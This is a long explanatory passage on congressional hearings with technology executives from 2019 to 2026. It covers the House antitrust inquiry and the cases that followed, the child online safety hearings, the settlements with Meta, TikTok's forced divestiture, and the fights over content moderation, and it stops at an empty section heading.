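The House Judiciary Committee's antitrust subcommittee began investigating Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook in June 2019. David Cicilline, a Rhode Island Democrat, led the investigation, at first with Republican support. His staff spent a year gathering evidence before the chief executives appeared, which the committees that questioned Zuckerberg in 2018 had not done. They collected nearly 1.3 million documents, interviewed more than 240 people, and took submissions from 38 antitrust experts, according to the House Judiciary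 Committee's *Judiciary Antitrust Subcommittee Investigation Reveals Digital Economy Highly Concentrated* (2020). The subcommittee held seven hearings, some of which the Columbia Journalism Review judged "crass grandstanding", though it thought others had produced tough questions.

On July 29, 2020, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Tim Cook of Apple, Sundar Pichai of Google and Zuckerberg testified by video for five and a half hours. It was Bezos's first appearance before Congress, and he agreed only after the committee threatened a subpoena.

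Jerrold Nadler, the Judiciary Committee's chairman, asked Zuckerberg about emails from February 2012, shortly before Facebook bought the photo app Instagram for $1 billion. In them, Facebook's finance chief asked whether the purpose of such purchases was to "neutralize a potential competitor", to hire talented people or to improve Facebook's own product. Zuckerberg answered that it was a combination of neutralizing a competitor and improving the product. Less than an hour later, he wrote again to say he had not meant that Facebook would buy companies to stop them from competing. At the hearing, he said that Instagram's success had been far from certain and that the FTC had reviewed the purchase in 2012 and allowed it.

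Mary Gay Scanlon, a Pennsylvania Democrat, asked Bezos about Diapers.com, which Amazon's internal documents described as a leading short-term competitor. The documents also showed that Amazon was prepared to lose more than $200 million on diapers in a single month. Amazon bought the weakened company in 2010. Bezos said he did not remember the details.

Bezos was more candid about Amazon's use of data from the businesses that sell on its site. An Amazon lawyer had told the subcommittee in 2019 that the company did not use individual sellers' data to compete with them, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2020 that employees had done so. Bezos said that Amazon had a policy against it, but that he could not guarantee nobody had ever broken it. In March 2022 committee members from both parties asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Amazon had obstructed Congress, but the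 department has not charged anyone.

The Technology Policy Institute, a Washington research group, did not find the documents released with the hearing damning. It concluded that, taken with evidence about the markets, they mostly showed rapid growth and innovation. Wanting to beat a competitor is not illegal, and one email cannot show whether consumers ended up worse off. But because of the documents, the witnesses could not answer in generalities, as Zuckerberg had been able to do in 2018.

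The House Judiciary Committee's *Investigation of Competition in Digital Markets* (2020), the subcommittee's final report, came out on October 6. It recommended breaking up parts of the companies' businesses, forbidding them to favor their own products and making it much harder for them to buy competitors. It also criticized the agencies, finding that the FTC had issued only one rule defining an unfair method of competition in its first hundred years. EPIC's *House Judiciary Committee Reports on Competition in Digital Markets* (2020) highlighted that finding.

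Clifford Chance's *U.S. House Report on Competition in Digital Markets Focuses on Big Tech* (2020) noted that the inquiry had been bipartisan but the 449-page report was not. Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, published his own response. He accepted much of the evidence and wanted more money for enforcement, but rejected breakups. Other Republicans cared more about whether the companies suppressed conservative opinions.

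### Six bills and two small laws

In June 2021 members of both parties introduced bills based on the report, and the Judiciary Committee approved six of them after an overnight markup. One would have allowed the government to break up the largest platforms, and another would have restricted their acquisitions. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which had the best chance of passing, would have stopped the platforms from favoring their own products over those of businesses that depended on them.

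The Senate Judiciary Committee approved its version of that act 16 to 6 in January 2022. Two weeks later it voted 20 to 2 for the Open App Markets Act, which would have loosened Apple's and Google's control over how people install and pay for apps. The sponsors said they had enough votes to pass the first bill, but Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, never scheduled a floor vote on it. Neither bill reached the floor of either chamber.

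The companies lobbied hard against the act. They and their trade groups spent almost $95 million on lobbying of all kinds from the start of 2021 to the summer of 2022, by Bloomberg's count. Other groups paid for television ads in wavering senators' states. Cook and Pichai contacted senators personally. Amazon warned that the act could end fast, free delivery for Prime members, and Apple said that looser control over apps would expose iPhone users to malware.

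The bills probably failed for other reasons besides lobbying. Several California Democrats opposed them, and four other Democratic senators, including Ron Wyden, worried that companies would face lawsuits for removing hate speech. Some Republicans supported the act partly because they hoped it would lead to such lawsuits. Schumer would also have needed to spend scarce floor time on a bill that divided his party a few months before an election. The European Union adopted similar rules for the same companies in 2022, so the ideas were workable as legislation.

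Congress passed two of the six House bills as part of the spending law that President Joe Biden signed on December 29, 2022. They are the only laws that clearly came from the investigation. One raised the fee for government review of the largest mergers from $280,000 to $2.25 million and lowered it for small ones. The other made it harder for companies to move state antitrust suits to a different court, and Texas soon used it to bring its case over Google's advertising business back from New York.

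### Five federal cases

The Justice Department began investigating Google, and the FTC Facebook, in 2019, at about the same time as the House subcommittee and with their own subpoenas. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business two weeks after the subcommittee's report came out, and the FTC sued Facebook seven weeks after that. The report is sometimes credited with these lawsuits, but the government was already pursuing both companies under existing law, as it was with Microsoft in 1998.

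Judges in two cases have found that Google broke the law. In August 2024 a judge in Washington ruled that it had illegally protected its monopoly in search. A year later he ordered it to share some data with competitors, but let it keep its Chrome browser and continue paying Apple and others for placement. The government wants an appeals court to end those payments, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026), while Google wants the whole ruling overturned. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported in October that both sides had asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026.

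The second case, which the Justice Department filed in 2023, concerned software that places ads on websites. A judge in Virginia ruled against Google in 2025, but in September 2026 she declined to break up the business. Google must instead connect its products to competitors' products and stop favoring itself in ad auctions. The Department of Justice (2026) called this a significant victory. Sandeep Vaheesan, whose organization had filed a brief supporting a breakup, complained in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (2026) that two judges had now found Google guilty of illegal conduct and left it with the same competitive weapons.

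The case against Meta has the closest connection to the House's evidence. At the 2025 trial, the FTC's lawyers questioned Zuckerberg about the same Instagram emails that Nadler had used. But the FTC had gathered its own evidence, so the subcommittee had publicized the emails, not supplied them. Judge James Boasberg dismissed the case in November 2025 because he found that Meta no longer had a monopoly, given the competition from TikTok and YouTube. The emails couldn't settle that question because they were about Zuckerberg's motives in 2012. In October 2026, the FTC was asking an appeals court to revive the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

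The other two cases have not reached trial. The Justice Department sued Apple in March 2024 over its control of the iPhone, and by July 2026 the two sides had begun to discuss a settlement, according to The Irish Times (2026). The FTC sued Amazon in September 2023, accusing it of keeping prices high by punishing sellers who offered lower prices elsewhere. A judge in Seattle is due to begin trying that case on March 29, 2027, according to *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026).

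The subcommittee probably influenced the Amazon case through Lina Khan, a staff lawyer who helped write its 2020 report and became chair of the FTC in June 2021. Under her, the FTC refiled its case against Facebook after the judge rejected the first version, and later sued Amazon. Her work for the subcommittee raised her standing in Washington, but she was already known for a 2017 law review article about Amazon's market power, published two years before the investigation began.

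## Child safety on social media, 2021 to 2026

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a departing Facebook employee, copied tens of thousands of pages of the company's internal documents and gave them to Congress, securities regulators and the *Wall Street Journal*. Senators have questioned social media companies about harm to children ever since. By October 2026 Congress had passed two narrow laws, one on reporting child exploitation and one on removing intimate images, but no general law on children's safety online. State attorneys general got more from Meta than Congress did, including a settlement worth up to $17.1 billion, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026).

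### What Facebook's research on teenagers measured

The finding that drew the most attention came from an internal Facebook slide about Instagram, which read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The figure came from a survey of about 2,500 teenage users in the United States and Britain and covered only girls who had felt bad about their bodies. About a third of them thought Instagram made the feeling worse, roughly a fifth thought it helped, and the rest saw no difference. Facebook pointed out that for the survey's eleven other problems, including loneliness and anxiety, girls who had the problem were more likely to say Instagram helped than that it hurt.

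The researchers had asked teenagers to judge the cause of their own feelings, with no comparison group of teenagers who didn't use Instagram, so the survey couldn't establish how much harm Instagram did. It showed, however, that Facebook knew many girls blamed the app. In March 2021, Zuckerberg had told a House committee that using social apps to connect with people could benefit mental health. In August, Facebook had declined to give senators its research on the question.

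Haugen testified on October 5, 2021, to a Senate Commerce subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. She told the senators several times that she had not worked on child safety, and Facebook quickly repeated this. She was valuable as a witness because of the documents and because she could explain how the company used such research.

On September 27, before Haugen testified, Facebook paused its plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13, so her testimony cannot have caused the pause. The *Journal*'s stories are the obvious cause, and 44 attorneys general had asked Facebook in May to drop the project. But Blumenthal's subcommittee was due to question Antigone Davis, Facebook's head of safety, three days after the announcement, and that hearing may have affected the timing.

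### Adam Mosseri and the optional break

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, appeared before the same subcommittee on December 8. The day before, Instagram introduced "Take a Break", a reminder that users could switch on to interrupt long sessions. It also said it would stop strangers from tagging teenagers and would give parents some controls the following March. Mosseri proposed that an industry body set standards for age checks and parental controls. Blumenthal replied that the time for self-regulation was over.

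In March 2022, Instagram released the parental controls it had promised and the chronological feed Mosseri had mentioned to the senators. But Facebook had talked publicly about break reminders since September 2021, so the hearing probably determined when they were announced more than the decision to build them. Teenagers could also ignore the reminders or never turn them on.

### Five chief executives in January 2024

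The Senate Judiciary Committee held the largest of these hearings, on the sexual exploitation of children online, on January 31, 2024. Zuckerberg and Shou Chew of TikTok testified voluntarily, while Linda Yaccarino of X, Evan Spiegel of Snap and Jason Citron of Discord testified under subpoena. X and Discord would not accept the subpoenas on their chief executives' behalf, so the committee enlisted the US Marshals Service to deliver them.

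Six days before the hearing, Meta began blocking messages from strangers to younger teenagers by default. X had also announced that it would hire 100 content moderators in Austin, Texas, and Snap had endorsed the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which Blumenthal and Blackburn had introduced after their 2021 hearings. At the hearing, Yaccarino endorsed both KOSA and the STOP CSAM Act, a bill by the committee's chairman, Dick Durbin, to let victims of child sexual abuse sue platforms. Zuckerberg, Chew and Citron supported parts of KOSA or wanted changes to it.

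Parents in the audience held photographs of children who had died. Senator Josh Hawley told Zuckerberg to apologize to the parents, and he stood, turned around and said he was sorry for everything they had been through. Hawley also asked whether he would compensate the families, and Zuckerberg did not commit to doing so. The demand for compensation was as specific as the demands senators made of Wells Fargo in 2016. But Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so its board could not overrule him as the bank's board had overruled Stumpf.

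Senators Blumenthal and Blackburn released internal Meta emails alongside the hearing. In one from August 2021, Nick Clegg, who ran Meta's global affairs, asked Zuckerberg for more staff to work on users' well-being. The release gave the email a bigger audience, but Massachusetts had already described the request in a lawsuit against Meta, a fuller version of which became public in November 2023.

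Meta made a larger change in September 2024, when it began moving teenagers into "Teen Accounts", which are private by default. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings. Meta announced the accounts the day before a House committee was due to mark up the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). The markup and the lawsuits that states had filed in 2023 are both more likely reasons for the change than a hearing held eight months earlier.

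### Two laws that executives did not carry

President Biden signed the REPORT Act on May 7, 2024. It requires online services to notify the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children of suspected child sex trafficking and attempts to lure children, which they previously did not have to report. They must also keep the reported material for a year instead of 90 days, and they face higher fines for failing to report. Senators Jon Ossoff and Blackburn sponsored the bill, and the Senate passed it unanimously in December 2023, more than a month before the chief executives testified. Their hearing may have helped it pass the House, but the bill had no organized opposition and needed little help. Durbin's STOP CSAM Act, which the companies had more reason to fear, did not pass.

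The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including fakes made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. A field hearing that Senator Ted Cruz held in Texas in June 2024 contributed to the law, but its witnesses were victims rather than technology executives. Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager who did more for the law than any executive, described how a classmate had made fake nude pictures of her. Melania Trump later lobbied for the bill, Meta and other large platforms endorsed it, and the House passed it 409 to 2. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that the law has no real penalty for false removal requests, so people could use it to take down lawful material.

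### The Kids Online Safety Act

KOSA would go further by imposing a "duty of care", requiring platforms to take reasonable steps in designing features to prevent certain harms to minors, such as eating disorders, compulsive use and sexual exploitation. Blumenthal and Blackburn cited Haugen's disclosures when they introduced the bill in February 2022, which clearly connects it to her testimony.

The January 2024 hearing probably helped the Kids Online Safety Act gain votes, but so did a revision of the bill. Groups that represent gay and transgender people had feared that conservative state attorneys general would use its duty of care against material about them. In February 2024 the sponsors changed the bill so that only the Federal Trade Commission could enforce that duty. Several of the groups dropped their opposition, and the number of Senate sponsors passed sixty. Parents whose children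 had died also lobbied Chuck Schumer for a vote. On July 30 the Senate passed the bill by 91 to 3, with Ron Wyden, Rand Paul and Mike Lee opposed.

The Senate had attached a children's privacy bill, usually called COPPA 2.0, to the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). It would extend to teenagers under 17 the protections that a 1998 law gives children under 13, and ban advertising targeted at minors. Senator Edward Markey had proposed versions of it since 2011, long before Frances Haugen testified. A House committee approved a weaker version of KOSA in September 2024, but Speaker Mike Johnson said he worried about its effect on free speech and did not bring it to the floor, and both bills expired at the end of the year.

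In June 2026 the House passed its own package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, by 267 to 117. The bill would require "reasonable policies" against certain harms, along with parental controls for games, messages and AI chatbots, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). A deal between committee leaders added privacy protections for minors and let states keep stricter laws. The bill has no duty of care, and Blumenthal called it "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026). On August 5 the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved KOSA as part of a package that also covers AI companies, according to Birnbaum's *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (2026).

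Jury verdicts and a White House offer more plausibly explain this movement than any hearing does. Two juries found against Meta in March. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) includes a photograph of Zuckerberg leaving a meeting in the office of John Thune, the Senate majority leader, on March 26, the day after the second verdict. Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* that by June the administration was offering to help pass KOSA if Congress would also block state AI laws.

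Shortly before the October recess, Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass KOSA by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block, and Paul objected. Members of both chambers called the duty of care a red line. Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) reported that Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, still hoped to add a minimum age to a compromise after the midterm elections. Her own bill originally would have banned social media for children under 16, but in September a House committee changed it to require parental consent before platforms process those children's data.

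### Speech, privacy and the evidence of harm

Free-speech groups argue that a platform facing liability for eating disorders or depression will remove all posts that mention these conditions, including those that help people recover. KOSA's sponsors reply that the bill is about design features such as autoplay and does not stop minors from searching for information. The distinction is hard to maintain, because the main design feature of a social media feed is how it selects what to show. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression objects more broadly to the House bill. Its legislative director, Carolyn Iodice, told Roll Call that the government may pursue people who use a service to do harm but may not "redesign the architecture of the places we use for speech". Courts have taken such arguments seriously. In 2023 a federal judge blocked California's law on the design of online services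 for children before it took effect.

The privacy objection to KOSA is that it would lead companies to check users' ages. Supporters rely on the bill's disclaimer that it does not require age verification. Joe Mullin of the EFF, writing on Techdirt, called the disclaimer hollow, because a company that must treat minors differently has to know which users are minors. Many companies would ask everyone for identification or a face scan. Mullin's argument is stronger, though it applies to almost any rule that protects only children, including the terms states have since negotiated with Meta.

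Evidence on how much harm social media does remains mixed. In December 2023 a National Academies committee found that research did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. Most studies measure correlation, which could arise because unhappy teenagers use their phones more. But Vivek Murthy, then the surgeon general, warned that year that nobody had shown social media to be safe enough for children. Social media could also seriously harm a minority of adolescents even if its average effect is near zero, and companies have kept much of the best data to themselves.

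Some of that data came out through litigation. Court filings made public in November 2025 described Project Mercury, a 2020 Meta experiment in which people stopped using Facebook for a week. They reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness than people who kept using it. Meta dropped the project and later called its method flawed. Participants knew they had stopped, which could have affected their answers, but an experiment is still better evidence of cause than the survey Haugen disclosed.

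Other critics consider the House bill too weak. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor, argued that companies could use it to defend themselves in court. Frank Pallone, who negotiated the compromise, called it "a floor, not the ceiling" and said states could still enact a duty of care.

### More whistleblowers

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Facebook, had returned to Instagram as a consultant. On the day Haugen testified, he emailed Zuckerberg about a survey in which roughly one in eight users aged 13 to 15 reported an unwanted sexual advance in the previous week. He told a Senate subcommittee about it in November 2023. In September 2025 he and academic researchers published tests of 47 Instagram safety tools for teenagers and judged nearly two-thirds ineffective or no longer available. Meta disputed the results.

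Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, testified in April 2025 at a hearing mostly about the company's dealings with China. She also alleged that the company had helped advertisers reach teenagers when they felt worthless, for example after a girl deleted a selfie. Meta called her testimony false. At Meta's request, an arbitrator had already ordered her to stop promoting her memoir. The hearing gave her a chance to speak publicly after that order had limited her ability to do so, as Waxman's subcommittee had done for DeNoble in 1994.

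In September 2025, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told senators that company lawyers had suppressed evidence of harm to children in virtual reality. Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said strangers had sexually propositioned his younger brother. Sattizahn said a manager had the recording deleted. Meta responded that since 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies in its virtual reality division on social issues, including young people's safety.

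According to the documents these whistleblowers gave Congress, Meta tightened legal control over sensitive research after Haugen's disclosures. Its lawyers advised researchers on wording, and on running studies through the legal department so that attorney-client privilege might protect them. At the 2021 hearings, senators had publicized Meta's research to make the company act on the findings. If the documents are right, a side effect was that Meta wrote fewer findings down. Neither 2025 hearing has led to a law.

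### What the states and juries obtained

A coalition of attorneys general began investigating Instagram in 2021, soon after the *Journal*'s stories. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer who had spent years suing asbestos companies, has said Haugen's disclosures led him to found a firm for families harmed by social media. His firm represented the young woman who won $6 million in Los Angeles in March 2026. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and the jury found that both products were negligently designed. AP (2026) reported that Meta appealed in July.

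A New Mexico jury had ruled against Meta the day before, under a state consumer protection law from 1970, and set penalties of $375 million. In August a judge added $567 million, mostly for treatment and prevention, and ordered Meta to improve its age checks and limit teenagers' time on its apps (AP's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026)). Meta said it would appeal. In October another New Mexico judge ordered the company to pay $25 billion, but that case was about Cambridge Analytica and user privacy (The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico* (2026)).

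Meta settled with 47 states on August 26, a week into a federal trial in Oakland, California, and before Zuckerberg was due to testify. The settlement limits children to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined. It also requires pauses after 15 minutes of continuous use, blocks access from midnight to 6 a.m. and stops notifications during school hours, according to *Attorney General Weiser announces historic settlement with Meta Platforms*, which Boyce (2026) wrote for Colorado's attorney general. The time limits last five years. If Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube accept comparable terms, each platform's limit falls to one hour for ten years. An independent auditor will check whether the measures work.

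The states' deal with Meta still needed a court's approval when they announced it, and the maximum payment is less than a tenth of Meta's 2025 revenue. But the deal includes compulsory breaks, an auditor and a judge to enforce the terms, whereas Mosseri had offered the Senate a break reminder that teenagers could leave turned off.

Congress supplied little of the evidence for these cases. The states and private plaintiffs could demand Meta's files and question its executives for hours under oath, and by trial they had far more material than Haugen had copied. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Béjar testified in Oakland about how Meta put profit before safety, but lawyers could have found him without the Senate's help.

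Executives' testimony to Congress proved more useful in court. In their complaint, the states listed 2021 testimony by Davis and Mosseri among the public statements they called misleading. In Los Angeles, the plaintiff's lawyer confronted Zuckerberg with his testimony to Congress that Meta did not give Instagram's teams goals for increasing the time people spent on it. The lawyer then produced internal documents that set such goals. Zuckerberg answered that the company had once had them and later dropped them. A federal prosecutor would have to prove that a witness willfully lied to Congress, but a state suing under a consumer protection law usually needs to show only that a company's public statements were likely to mislead. Reassuring testimony that carries almost no criminal risk can therefore still cost the company money.

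## TikTok's forced sale and the dispute over content moderation, 2020 to 2026

While the child-safety bills stalled, Congress passed a law in April 2024 that required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or see the app banned. Closed briefings did more to pass the law than the famous hearing with TikTok's chief executive, and the president then declined to enforce it for a year. Congress passed no general law in the separate dispute over which posts platforms should remove, but by 2025 Meta and YouTube had given House Republicans much of what they wanted.

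### Five hours with Shou Chew

In August 2020, President Trump tried to prohibit dealings with ByteDance and ordered it to sell TikTok's American business. Courts blocked the prohibition. ByteDance then spent 2021 and 2022 negotiating a security agreement with the executive branch, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) recounts. Officials feared that China could use its laws to obtain Americans' data from ByteDance or influence what they saw on TikTok. They decided the company's offer did not remove these risks, and the talks stalled.

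Shou Chew, TikTok's chief executive, testified to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on March 23, 2023. The session lasted five hours, according to Michigan Public's *Lawmakers grilled TikTok CEO Chew for 5 hours in a high-stakes hearing* (2023). Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair, told him "Your platform should be banned" before he spoke.

Chew defended TikTok by pointing to Project Texas, a plan to store Americans' data on servers run by the US company Oracle, have only vetted staff in a separate American unit control access to it, and let outsiders check the app's code. "Ownership is not at the core of addressing these concerns," he said, according to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023). McMorris Rodgers asked whether he was 100 percent certain that China could not use the app to promote aggression against Taiwan. He promised that no government would manipulate TikTok, which she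 took as a no. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat, called Project Texas "simply not acceptable".

Three months before Chew testified, ByteDance admitted that employees had used TikTok data to track journalists. Chew disputed at the hearing that this was spying, and a year later McMorris Rodgers quoted his answer when she opened the hearing on the TikTok bill. The quotation is direct evidence that the committee used his testimony, although she had already decided her position on TikTok when he gave it.

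### A bill written in private

After the hearing, very little happened in public. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's own chronology, *TikTok on the Clock* (2024), lists a letter in April 2023 and then nothing until March 2024. The main Senate bill, the RESTRICT Act, had 26 co-sponsors, but one analyst told The Dispatch that it "just died on the vine." It stalled over how much discretion it gave the commerce secretary.

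Meanwhile, a small group was secretly drafting a replacement. The New York Times' 'Thunder Run' (2024) describes the effort, based on interviews with 15 lawmakers, aides and officials. The effort began in March 2023, the month Chew testified, when McMorris Rodgers discussed a bill with Steve Scalise, the House majority leader. By August the group had chosen to work through the House Select Committee on China, led by Republican Mike Gallagher and Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi. In November the group, still fewer than 20 people, brought in the Justice Department, which advised on wording that could survive a First Amendment challenge. An aide to Scalise said keeping lobbyists away was a main reason for the secrecy.

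Some members accused TikTok of promoting pro-Palestinian videos during the war in Gaza, and Krishnamoorthi said the conflict made them more willing to support regulation. Justice Department, FBI and intelligence officials briefed House committees, and later senators, on the risks of Chinese ownership.

Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi introduced the bill on March 5, 2024. Two days later, the House Energy and Commerce Committee held a hearing that was open to the public for sixteen minutes. Members heard two opening statements, then voted 43 to 0 to continue behind closed doors, according to the committee's transcript, *Legislation to Protect American Data and National Security from Foreign Adversaries* (2024). Pallone complained that the process was too rushed for a bill with "very complex constitutional concerns". That afternoon the committee approved the bill 50 to 0, according to Roll Call's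 *House panel votes for TikTok divestiture, curtailed data brokering* (2024).

TikTok, which had thought it was still negotiating over Project Texas, sent its users a pop-up message urging them to call Congress. Some offices received hundreds of calls, several apparently from children. Krishnamoorthi said this turned "a lot of lean yeses into hell yeses". The House passed the bill 352 to 65 on March 13. When the Senate hesitated, House leaders attached it to a foreign aid package and extended the deadline for a sale from six months to nine. The Senate passed the package 79 to 18 on April 23, and President Biden signed it the next day.

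Chew's hearing may have encouraged Scalise and McMorris Rodgers to start their talks, though the talks could equally have begun before it. The hearing also gave TikTok its only chance to answer the committee in public, since the officials who appeared in March 2024 testified without anyone from the company present. But a year of hostile publicity had not advanced the Senate's bill, while the briefings and the drafting won the House committee's unanimous support.

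The secrecy of the closed hearing became a problem in the court case that followed, where the government filed a transcript with whole pages blacked out. Phillips reports in *Here’s the transcript of the secret briefing* that Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, objected to asking judges to uphold a law on evidence that TikTok could not see. The Supreme Court avoided the problem by relying on the public record alone. On January 17, 2025, it upheld the law 9 to 0, mainly because of the amount of data China could collect from 170 million American users. The Court cited the committee's written report when describing the Chinese laws that bind ByteDance.

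### A law the president would not enforce

The law took effect on January 19, 2025. TikTok went offline for a few hours and returned after President-elect Trump promised to delay enforcement. Apple and Google were more cautious because the law let the government fine app stores up to $5,000 per user. They kept TikTok out of their stores until February 13, according to Engadget's *Here are the letters*, by which time the Justice Department had assured them in writing that they would not be penalized.

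The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days if the president certified to Congress that a sale was making progress. As Brookings pointed out, Trump instead repeatedly promised not to enforce the law. Savage reports in *Trump Claims Sweeping Power to Nullify Laws, Letters on TikTok Ban Show* that Attorney General Pam Bondi told companies the ban had to give way to Trump's "core presidential national security and foreign affairs powers". The Justice Department wrote to ten companies, and in many of the letters it "irrevocably" gave up any claim against them for breaking the law.

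Executive Functions' *An Authority to License Illegal Conduct* argues that these letters went much further than an administration's usual choice of which cases to bring, because they told companies that they could lawfully do what the statute forbids and tried to bind future administrations. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government’s Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, called the government's position a radical theory that would let a president ignore Congress on foreign affairs whenever its laws were inconvenient. The objection is hard to answer, since the Supreme Court had upheld the law three days before Trump took office.

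In September 2025 Trump declared that a proposed deal met the law's requirements and gave the parties another 120 days to complete it, according to Law360's *TikTok Divestiture Deal Revolves Around IP Considerations* (2025). The deal closed on January 22, 2026. Oracle, the private-equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX together own 45 percent of the new American company. Affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors hold nearly a third, and ByteDance keeps 19.9 percent. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) put the new company's value at about $14 billion, roughly what analysts think TikTok earns from American advertising a year.

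The new company licenses its recommendation algorithm from ByteDance and retrains it on American data, and Oracle checks compliance. Fortune (2026) noted that this closely resembles the plan ByteDance had offered years earlier, which both leaders of Chew's hearing had rejected. The two arrangements differ mainly in who owns the company.

The deal's legality remains in dispute. The statute rules out "any operational relationship" with ByteDance, including cooperation on the algorithm. Lawfare asked why the algorithm needs such intense monitoring if no such relationship remains, and added that Apple and Google can probably rely on the president's certification either way. In March 2026, two technology investors asked a federal appeals court to find that the deal breaks the law (Swift, 2026, *Trump's US TikTok divestiture deal challenged in new suit*). In a later filing, *Tan v. Trump Motion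 to Amend* (2026), they allege that ByteDance can still take Americans' data and push propaganda to them, and say a whistleblower wants to join the case.

The law had an effect even though it was not enforced. Chew had told Congress that ownership was not the issue, but ByteDance has since given up four-fifths of the business, which it probably would not have done without the threat of a ban. However, the president chose the buyers and decided what counted as compliance, so Congress got a change of ownership without the full separation the statute required.

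Congress has also had trouble finding out how the arrangement works. The Select Committee on China spent five months negotiating for Will Farrell, the new company's security chief, to appear in public on September 15, 2026. He would have been the first executive of the American company to do so in the House since the deal (Rozen, 2026, *TikTok US chief security officer to testify before US House*). TikTok withdrew on August 27, the day after Meta's settlement with the states, saying it could not answer questions about child safety. John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, replied that none of the session was about children (Levine, 2026, *TikTok Backs Out of House Meeting to Avoid Kids Safety Questions*). TikTok is now due at an open roundtable on December 15 (Kommersant's *The Information*, 2026). The committee used its subpoena power on three Chinese telecom companies in 2025, but it has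 negotiated with TikTok over the roundtable.

### Opposite complaints about the same companies

Republicans and Democrats could agree on TikTok because they wanted the same remedy, but they wanted opposite remedies for content moderation, the rules platforms use to remove, label or hide posts.

On October 28, 2020, six days before the presidential election, Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai and Jack Dorsey, then the head of Twitter, testified by video to the Senate Commerce Committee. They had agreed to appear after the committee voted unanimously to authorize subpoenas. Two weeks before the hearing, Twitter had blocked links to a *New York Post* story about Joe Biden's son Hunter, and Facebook had limited the story's spread. Republicans called this censorship. Democrats were more worried about false claims that the companies left up. Brian Schatz, a Democrat, refused to ask questions, calling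 the hearing an attempt to bully the companies before an election.

The hearing probably did lead Twitter to unlock the *Post*'s account. Twitter had reversed its decision on the links within days, but it would not unlock the account unless the newspaper deleted its original tweets. Senator Ted Cruz attacked Dorsey over this, and two days later Twitter dropped the condition and unlocked the account. The demand was specific and easy for Twitter to meet.

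The same three executives testified about misinformation and extremism before a House committee on March 25, 2021, eleven weeks after the attack on the Capitol. Democrats now held the majority. Mike Doyle, a Pennsylvania Democrat, asked each executive to say yes or no to whether his platform bore some responsibility for the attack. Dorsey gave a qualified yes, and the other two would not give a one-word answer. Zuckerberg suggested that large platforms should keep Section 230's protection only if they had adequate systems for removing unlawful material. Like the Honest Ads Act, this requirement would have placed little burden on Facebook.

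Members of both parties threatened to weaken Section 230 at these hearings, but Republican proposals would typically punish companies for removing lawful posts, while Democratic proposals would punish them for leaving harmful posts up. Trump vetoed the annual defense bill in December 2020 partly because it did not repeal Section 230, and Congress overrode the veto. In May 2024, weeks after the TikTok law they had backed was enacted, McMorris Rodgers and Pallone proposed ending Section 230 by a fixed date to force Congress to replace it. Congress has not passed that proposal or any other to cut back the law's protection, apart from FOSTA's exception for sex trafficking. The Republican approach also has a constitutional problem, because the Supreme Court said in 2024 that a platform's choices about which posts to present can be protected speech.

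### Subpoenas for the platforms' emails

Republicans changed their approach after taking control of the House in January 2023. In February, Jim Jordan, the new chairman of the Judiciary Committee, subpoenaed Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft for their communications with the Biden administration about content moderation. That July he scheduled a vote to hold Zuckerberg in contempt, then called it off after Meta handed over internal documents. Meta eventually produced thousands of documents and made a dozen employees available for transcribed interviews.

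One exchange from July 2021 was especially useful to Jordan. Meta's Nick Clegg asked why Facebook had been removing claims that COVID-19 was man-made. A colleague answered that the company had been under pressure from the administration and others to do more, and that it shouldn't have removed the claims.

On August 26, 2024, Zuckerberg wrote to Jordan that senior Biden officials had "repeatedly pressured" Meta over COVID-19 posts, including jokes, and that he regretted not objecting more openly. He also wrote that Meta had made the decisions to remove posts itself. On January 7, 2025, Meta announced that it would end fact-checking by outside organizations in the United States, replace it with notes written by users, and relax its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender.

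Alphabet followed in September 2025, after Jordan had subpoenaed it again that March. Its lawyers wrote to him that the Biden administration's pressure had been "unacceptable and wrong". They said YouTube would offer a way back to people it had banned under COVID-19 and election rules it had since dropped. The program it started in October let many of them apply to open a new channel but did not restore their old ones.

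### Why Meta and YouTube changed course

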